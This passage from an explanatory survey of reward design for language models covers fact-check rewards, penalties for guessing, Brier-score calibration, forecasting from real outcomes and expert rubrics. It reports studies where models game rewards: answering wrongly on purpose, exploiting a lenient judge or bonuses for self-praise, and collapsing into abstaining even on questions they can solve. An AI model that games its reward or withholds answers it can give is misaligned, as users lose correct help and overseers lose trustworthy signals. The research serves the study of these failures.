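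The model stayed informative mainly because training penalized it for moving away from the starting model. In one comparison, a penalty weight β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented them. The team also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. A developer who copies the reward without these safeguards may get a model that says very little.

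### When the evidence is missing or wrong

Few web pages may mention the opening date of a small railway station. If the checker finds none of them, a rule that requires support gives the model no credit for the correct date, while a rule that only requires no contradiction accepts any date. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, so their training largely avoided this problem rather than solving it. Recent events are also hard to check, because pages written before a change will contradict an answer that is now correct.

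Sources can also be wrong. If several local-history sites have copied a wrong date from one another, the procedure will label that date as supported. The policy may well have learned the date from the same pages, in which case the reward reinforces the error. Neither of the two training experiments measured how often this happens. Both also used retrieved documents to grade long answers after training, so the same error could be counted as correct in both training and testing.

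A fact check also depends on which documents it uses. A retriever that searches for passages similar to the answer may favour pages that contain the same mistake. If the answer repeats a user's misconception, that misconception could influence which evidence is retrieved, even though the user never rates anything.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) avoid this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* by searching with the question alone. Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults a short note written from the retrieved passages. The answers they used to develop it included 26 that people found correct but that had been marked wrong against a dataset's reference list. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for judges also given retrieved facts.

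On new answers, FactForm gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073 and took an average of 0.082 away from correct ones. Treating these as the false positive and false negative rates gives a J of about 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best of eight other graders. That grader gave wrong answers an average of only 0.027, so it might be the safer reward, because a policy can learn to trigger false positives. Feng and colleagues designed FactForm for evaluation and didn't test it in training.

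The judge can misread even good documents, just as judges with a reference answer sometimes accept wrong answers. Such errors add up in long answers. If a judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 2% of true claims, an answer with 20 true claims loses an all-or-nothing reward about a third of the time.

### Rewards for predicting what people wrote

Documents can supply a reward without a judge or search. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes two methods that do this. RPT rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing text. In RLP, the model first writes reasoning, and the reward depends on how much the reasoning improves its prediction. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word from 20% to 60%, its logarithm rises by ln 3, about 1.10.

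This resembles rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, except that the target is whatever the author wrote. The supply of text is enormous, and no user or rater can influence the result. Predicting the next line of a mathematics textbook often requires working out the correct one, so the reward may favour sound reasoning there.

But if seven out of ten pages give the wrong date for the station, the best prediction is the wrong date. Although the signal comes from outside the model, its errors match common misconceptions, which the model has probably learned from similar text.

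Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of falsehoods for models that predict text well, even when every source is accurate. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't use the rest of the text to work out a birthday it hasn't learned.

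### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests and training methods discourage models from saying they don't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is therefore always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

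The remedy is to make errors cost more than abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. If the answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t, so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

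Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Without it, a model has no basis for deciding whether to submit a guess with a 60% chance of being correct, since the right choice differs between a quiz and a medical question. Several school examinations have penalized wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty.

The same change also affects training. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a GRPO group with one abstention and one wrong answer. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both earn 0, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the abstention gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

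### How a penalty can silence a model

An ideal decision-maker would respond to the penalty by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold, but training may make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can lead a model to abstain on every question. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they receive the same reward and learning stops.

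Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, may not prevent a model from ceasing to answer. Let a be the probability that the model attempts an answer. In their analysis, training adjusts an internal score that determines a, and the effect of each adjustment is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty's effect contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward's effect as the model approaches complete silence.

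The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model can abstain during training, and its decisions on different questions share parameters, so that learning to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones. As the model abstains more, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model eventually began answering again, but the team ran that test only once. The proofs cover simplified policies that don't fully match an ordinary language model.

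GRPO can also change the threshold. Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one attempts an answer. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 3 or 30. Under the −3 rule, the model should abstain on a question it gets right 60% of the time, but the average advantage of answering is 0.6 × 3.87 − 0.4 × 3.87, or about 0.77. The threshold here has moved from 75% to 50%. Versions of GRPO that subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoid this change.

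Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use it. A medical service could then hide answers below 90% confidence and a quiz app those below 50%, without training the model twice. This works only if the reward makes the model state its confidence honestly.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

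A *scoring rule* gives a score to a stated confidence c once it is known whether the answer was correct. The rule is *proper* if, whatever the true probability p of being correct, stating c = p gives the best expected score. It is *strictly* proper if every other statement does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which a meteorology journal published in 1950 for comparing forecasts with the actual weather. As a reward, it is

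$$-(c - r^*)^2$$

where $r^*$ is again the true reward, 1 or 0. The score's expected value is −p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
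| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were minus the distance between c and $r^*$, a model with a 70% chance of being correct would get an average reward of −0.42 for stating 70% and −0.30 for stating 100%, which would encourage it to exaggerate.

Used alone, the Brier score can reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer. An absurd answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right gets −0.21 on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding 1 for a correct answer. If the model honestly states its chance of being right, p, its expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. The honest attempt now earns 0.49 on average, while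 the absurd answer still earns 0.

The balance between the correctness bonus and the calibration score matters. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt at a hard question. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has the same defect below about 65%, even with the correctness bonus. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with such rewards sometimes learn to answer wrongly on purpose on selected questions from practical datasets.

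Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the penalties for guessing. Suppose a model enters many quizzes at once, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. The model states a single confidence c instead of deciding separately whether to answer in each quiz. It then answers in every quiz whose threshold is below c and abstains in the rest. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward of Damani and colleagues.

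### What calibration training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

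| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary correctness training worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. An average gap of 21 points is still large, however, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward. With the reasoning but not the Brier term, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.34.

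A model can have low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that was correct 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, so it helps in deciding when to be cautious but misses many errors.

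### Confidence in whatever sets the reward

The Brier score depends on correctness labels, so it is only as reliable as the checker that supplies them. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate FP and rejects correct ones at rate FN, a model whose answer has probability p of being correct maximises its expected score by stating FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p, the probability that the checker will accept the answer. Feng and colleagues found that exact comparison with a reference list rejected 42% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With those rates, a model that is right 90% of the time should state 52%. A 75% confidence threshold would then make it withhold answers that are usually right.

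They observed a similar effect when choosing among methods for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The chosen methods had a Brier error 0.239 lower than the unadjusted confidence when answers were judged by exact comparison, but 0.103 higher when people judged them. With a threshold of 80%, these methods withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The difference was much smaller on a second set of questions and could have been due to chance there. Damani and colleagues also used exact comparison for their HotpotQA training, so their model may understate its confidence in correct answers with unusual wording.

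User approval would distort confidence in the opposite direction. In the earlier invented example, users with a false belief approved 65% of the wrong answers that agreed with them. If a developer used those ratings as the labels for a Brier score, the model would score best by stating 65% confidence in the falsehood. That figure would accurately estimate the chance of a thumbs-up, but readers would take it for the chance that the answer is true.

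## Can later events and measurements supply the reward?

Later events and measurements can supply the labels for a language model's Brier score, just as the next day's weather does for a weather forecaster's. This avoids the wrong labels that can come from faulty checkers and flattered users. It also works for some questions that nobody could answer when the model replied.

### The case for rewards from consequences

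Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that people who rate a model's answers usually do so before seeing the results. For example, they rate a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement* and think it limits what a model can learn, because raters won't reward a better method if they don't recognise it as better. Silver and Sutton favour *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the model acts, such as whether people enjoyed the cake, how a language student did in an exam, or how strong a new material is.

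They support this with a historical argument. A model trained to match experts of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained to match experts of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. Experts changed their minds by testing their ideas against the world. The argument applies to answer keys as well as ratings, since a key records what its authors believed.

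One objection, made in the blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward*, is that although measurements can reveal errors that imitation can't, people also learn a great deal from one another through language. A chemistry student looks up most melting points instead of measuring them, and a model can do the same.

Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes the suggestion that researchers already know, in outline, how to make such powerful agents follow instructions or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton propose using users' satisfaction to adjust which measurements count towards the reward, though they concede that this can't guarantee perfect alignment. Their proposal also makes the reward depend on user approval again. A user with a false belief about diet could steer the reward towards whichever measurements seem to confirm it.

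A grounded reward doesn't always measure correctness. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes, visits and sales alongside exam results and error rates. A like is a real event, but it only records approval.

### How a forecast earns a reward

Forecasting shows most clearly how a later event can supply a reward:

1. A developer writes a question with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F.
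2. The model looks for evidence and states a probability p.
3. After the date, a program looks up the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
4. The model earns a reward of −(p − y)², the Brier score from the previous section.

Neither a user's hopes nor the model's beliefs can change a forecast's score, unless so many people act on the forecast that they affect the event.

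In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live events in this way. At 20:00 each day, their system posed 500 questions about the following day, and the model made four forecasts for each. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the outcomes and updated the model. It discarded the questions whose outcomes weren't available in time, on average 35.65% of them. At that rate, about 320 questions a day remained, or around 2,600 over the eight days of training.

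Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. Han, Zhang and colleagues tested every daily version on the same 500 questions, so the improvement can't come from easier questions later in the week. But the models could find betting odds in their searches, so they may partly have learned to copy other people's forecasts.

### Past questions and leaked answers

Live training works best with events that resolve quickly. To avoid the wait, most teams use past events that happened after the model's training data ends, so the model doesn't already know the outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions about such events. The recorded answers were mostly sound, since another model that read the source articles agreed with them 95% of the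 time.

Past questions are only useful if the model can't find the answer. Searches can leak it, even when the developer restricts them by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71%, at least one page contained important information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, a page directly revealed the answer. Websites update old pages without changing their dates and add links to newer stories. With leak-free pages, a model had an average squared error of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the error fell to 0.10.

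A question can also contain its own answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer word for word. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After they removed the leaks, training on the same number of questions improved the model's forecasts.

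Even the choice of questions can give away answers. If a question asks whether an event will happen before 2030 and it has already resolved in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a "no" would normally have to wait until 2030. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their model only on questions whose original closing date had passed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that shuts down. It then appears in the news less often, so a program that writes questions from news articles will produce fewer about its later results. Seeing such a question is therefore a hint that the company survived.

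In all these cases the reward correctly reflects the outcome, but the model can earn it by finding the answer instead of predicting it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that stay open until training ends, so the model can't find the outcome by searching. But the outcome then can't supply the reward either, so the developer needs a substitute, such as written criteria for a good forecast.

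### The noise of a single outcome

An outcome reliably records what happened, but it is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. When a perfect forecaster gives events a 70% chance, 30% of them don't happen. A model that reasons poorly also has about an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, so Chandak and colleagues mostly used open-ended questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine.

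Suppose one forecaster predicts 70% of yes-or-no outcomes correctly and another 60%, with independent errors. On a single question, the chance that only the better forecaster is right is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, and the chance that only the worse one is right is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Otherwise the question doesn't separate them. After n questions, the better forecaster leads by 0.1n correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

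$$\sqrt{(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)\,n} \approx 0.67\sqrt{n}$$

After 25 questions, the better forecaster is ahead only about 72% of the time. It takes about 130 questions to raise this to 95%, and about 360 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

Making more forecasts on the same question doesn't reduce this noise, because the same outcome determines all their scores. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, GRPO favours the lowest forecasts in the group, whether the group has four members or 64. Reversing the rewards on whole questions, as Lv did in an experiment, had a similar effect. The noise averages out only over many questions, preferably about unrelated events. By the formula used earlier for judges with similar errors, 300 outcomes with an average correlation of 0.01 reduce the noise about as much as 75 independent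 ones.

GRPO can also turn the noise into overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and half of the forecasts in a group say 90% while the other half say 100%. The Brier score favours the 90% forecasts on average, because they do much better when the event doesn't happen and only slightly worse when it does. But as with penalties for wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so the better half gets an advantage of 1 and the worse half −1. The 100% forecasts do better nine times out of ten, so their average advantage is 0.8.

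Turtel and colleagues observed this problem in training. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Models can also memorise outcomes, so the team showed the model each question only once.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The table shows the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

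| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model beat o1, a much larger model from 2024, by a small margin that was only just statistically significant.

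Later teams started from stronger models. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic, 2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 past questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's usual background research and forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model may therefore have learned about later events that made some test questions easier. Turtel's team avoided this by testing only on questions from after the training period.

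Mantic did the research before training, so the reward couldn't improve the model's searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model run its own searches while training on 2,113 questions, with filters to remove later information. On 265 test questions, its average squared error was 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, though Afifi and colleagues describe their model as beating every frontier model they tested. The questions were difficult because the team left out those that market prices indicated were nearly settled, but the market itself scored 0.189. When the models could see the market price, none reliably beat it.

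The clearest gains in that experiment were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions the model answered, which rose from 79% to almost 100%. A developer might improve calibration by a similar amount by adjusting a model's stated probabilities afterwards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing the two approaches using the same data, model and computing budget.

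The most relevant result for general accuracy is that Chandak and colleagues' forecasting training also improved calibration on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on two sets of exam-style questions. None of these questions are about the future, so a reward based on news events can help a model judge its confidence in facts that no later event will test. But the team asked neutral questions, so the results don't show whether the model would remain well calibrated when a user states a false belief.

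They also found a weakness in Damani's reward, which is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and states 10% confidence, its average reward is only 0.1² = 0.01. Attempting hard questions therefore brought little reward, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a second point for a correct answer raises the average to 0.11 without changing which confidence is best to state, and it reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

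AI forecasters now do better than most people but not the best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 analyses, the median member of the public once ranked second on the benchmark ForecastBench, behind only expert "superforecasters", but had fallen to 22nd a year later, in October 2025. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, Mantic's system beat the community's combined forecast and most of the professionals. The system used general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting, so its success isn't evidence that rewards from outcomes work.

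### Simulators and laboratories

Measurements can provide rewards faster than news events, especially if a computer simulates the result. Silver and Sutton list systems that learned in simulators to play Go and StarCraft, solve a Rubik's cube and manage data-centre cooling. AlphaProof gets its rewards from a proof checker. It began with around 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

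Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the systems trained in simulators didn't go on to handle open-ended problems in the real world. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards that need less human supervision, notes that such rewards can still depend on rules and environments that people create. If a simulator overestimates the strength of one type of alloy by 10%, a policy can learn to propose that alloy, just as the models in Egashira's experiments learned to give near misses.

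Laboratory experiments avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they are slow. Silver and Sutton, whose laboratory examples are proposals rather than trained systems, point out that a new drug will still need trials that cannot happen overnight. A laboratory that ran 96 experiments a week would produce about 5,000 results a year, so it would need 20,000 years to match the number of proofs AlphaProof generated.

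Measurements also contain random errors, and a policy that searches for the best result will tend to find results that are high because of error. Suppose 1,000 materials all have a true strength of 100, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest reading will be about 116, so the largest reward goes to a material that is no better than the rest. Measuring the top candidates again would usually expose the mistake, but rerunning a simulation won't reveal a fault in the simulator, because the same fault will affect the new result.

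### What happens to the user afterwards

A chatbot's users also produce evidence after the conversation ends. A programmer may keep the code the chatbot suggested, undo the change, or discover a fault months later. Some of these signals measure correctness, while others are just another form of user approval.

| Signal | What it mainly measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A like, a purchase or a return visit | Approval | A false answer pleases the user |
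| The user accepts suggested code | Approval on a first reading | The error is hard to see |
| The code is still there a month later | A mixture of approval and correctness | Nobody has run the faulty part, or good code went because plans changed |
| The code breaks in use | Correctness | Somebody else's later change caused the failure |
| The user rates advice after acting on it | Correctness, if the consequences are visible | The result had another cause |
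| A student's exam result | How well the student learned the material | The student also had other help |

In the earlier example of the false restaurant booking, waiting could make users' ratings far more informative. Suppose that when users rate booking claims immediately, they approve 90% of both true and false ones, so J is 0. If they wait until they reach the restaurant, they might still approve 90% of the true claims but only 5% of the false ones, which would raise J to 0.85.

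Waiting for the result helps less when the result would have been the same whatever the advice. Suppose a chatbot recommends a useless cold remedy to some users and correctly tells others that it won't help. If 90% of both groups recover within a week and give a thumbs-up when they do, J is again 0. If some users also credit the remedy for their recovery, they may rate the false advice higher, which would make J negative.

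A developer could assign the two answers at random and measure how long people take to recover. The comparison would show that the remedy makes no difference, but it requires many users and an objective measure of recovery. The developer would also be deliberately giving some people bad advice, which is hard to justify when the risks are greater than those of a cold.

### Questions that events can and can't settle

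Later events and measurements can correct a mistake that the user, the annotators and the model all share. They can also reward a right answer that no expert knew in advance, such as the result of an election or the strength of a new material. An answer key can't do either until somebody observes the result and adds it.

The outcomes of many other questions arrive too late to train the model that answered them. If the effects of a diet take ten years to appear, the developer will have replaced the model long before then. The recorded outcomes can still help train a later model, but only if its advice is similar enough to the old model's for them to apply.

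A long task also produces very little feedback if its only reward comes at the end. A model might search ten times, misread one page and still make a good forecast, and the misreading can't be detected from the outcome. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for some problems, learning from final outcomes requires exponentially more data than learning from feedback on each step.

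Many questions have no later event that would reveal the answer. Nothing that happens now is likely to show when a small railway station opened, unless someone finds the date in an archive. A user who asks which of two jobs to take will see only the results of the one they choose.

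## What can experts and groups of people supply that user approval cannot?

An archivist could look up when the small railway station opened. Unlike the passenger who asked, the archivist knows where to search, has the time to do it and has no stake in which date is right. Knowledge helps a judge notice errors, while time and sources let them check claims they can't settle from memory. A judge with no stake in the answer also has less reason to prefer a flattering one. Experts can label statements as false, which Karbasi's theorem on detecting falsehoods requires.

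Experts make mistakes and disagree, and their time is expensive. Developers can make better use of that time by asking experts to write marking criteria or by giving them models as assistants. Developers can also combine the judgements of many ordinary people instead of using experts.

### How often experts err and disagree

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on AI-written reports about research questions. The specialists chose questions in subjects they had published on, and checked the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists got only 60.8% of these right, even though they knew their full pay depended on passing them.

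The researchers had altered a sentence to make it false in 120 of the 143 hidden tests. If the score only separated supported claims from unsupported ones, as the paper's later comparisons do, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists were right on 87 of the 143 claims, so they must have missed at least 33 of the false ones.

Doctors often disagree about a model's answers too. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, includes criteria that physicians wrote for judging the replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Each case was usually judged by two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree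 about 35% of the time, so the physicians disagreed only about a third less often than chance would predict.

Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors don't explain it. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer can therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving physicians fuller information, but most disagreement depends on details of the individual case that Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't predict.

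Asking more physicians also helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Two physicians who are each independently wrong on 13% of cases would disagree about as often as these did, and the majority of three such physicians would be wrong on about 5%. But the disagreement rate does not measure mistakes that physicians share.

Expert checking is also slow. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of checking. In *MathDebugger* (2025), 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers spent two months labelling errors in mathematical data, at a cost of about $50,000. GRPO with 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions needs 16,000 grades, which would take about 6,700 hours at 25 minutes each.

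### Rubrics as rewards

With a *rubric*, experts can do their work before training starts. A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt. In HealthBench, each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a person or a model judge marks whether the reply meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such marks into a reward:

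$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a particular mistake have a weight of 0.9.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. The two essential criteria are the correct formula and a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents. Three important ones cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. An optional one covers the interpretation of a laboratory value, and the last covers the risk of overcorrection.

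Suppose one answer covers everything but recommends far too high a dose. It fails only the dose criterion and earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another answer recommends the right dose and nothing else. It earns 1 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the mistake, which gives 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. If both are in the same GRPO group, training favours the dangerous answer. Unless a wrong dose cancels all other credit, adding up marks can reward thoroughness over correctness.

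Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to a judge that returned a single score from 1 to 10, and this generally worked better. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B scored on 1,000 HealthBench prompts after different kinds of training. All the rubric results use the single score.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
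| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone was about as useful as a reference answer alone, and using both worked best. This is probably because a model that lacks the correct answer, such as the right dose, can't make it a criterion. When the model was given trusted answers, its rubrics worked about as well as those written by people, so experts who have already supplied answers may not need to write the criteria too.

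These scores may overstate the improvement in accuracy because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both set the rewards and graded the trained models in the main experiments. Rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with direct scoring by a judge, but improved scores by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

### A wrong mark or a wrong rubric

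A bad answer can earn a high reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric contains the wrong criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then marked the answers against the same rubrics, and the researchers counted credit from the training judge as wrong only if all three rejected it.

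Under the weak judge, 39% of new credits on medical criteria were wrong early in training, and 65% were wrong at the end. On science prompts, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria, but new credits are for criteria the policy has just learned to get credit for, so they include the judging errors it has learned to exploit. The judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. With the stronger judge, 15–21% of new medical credits were wrong, and the share didn't rise during training.

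A better judge didn't fix the rubrics' flaws, however. The three strong models compared the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

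Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding answers mainly for what they included. About 90% of the weight went to criteria such as mentioning a fact or adding a disclaimer, and about 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims. Models wrote these rubrics, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench have a similar, smaller imbalance, with 76% of the weight on what an answer includes.

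One remedy is to add criteria that penalise mistakes, but someone has to anticipate those mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about likely mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think writing useful criteria of this kind may require human intuition and expertise. A more direct approach would be for experts to read the policy's latest answers and add criteria for the errors they find.

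A judge's tastes can also reintroduce approval as a training signal. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a blessing for the user. A small Qwen model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and reached 47.4 when trained without the bonus. It fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus and reached only 43.2 with the blessing bonus. The model being trained exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478.

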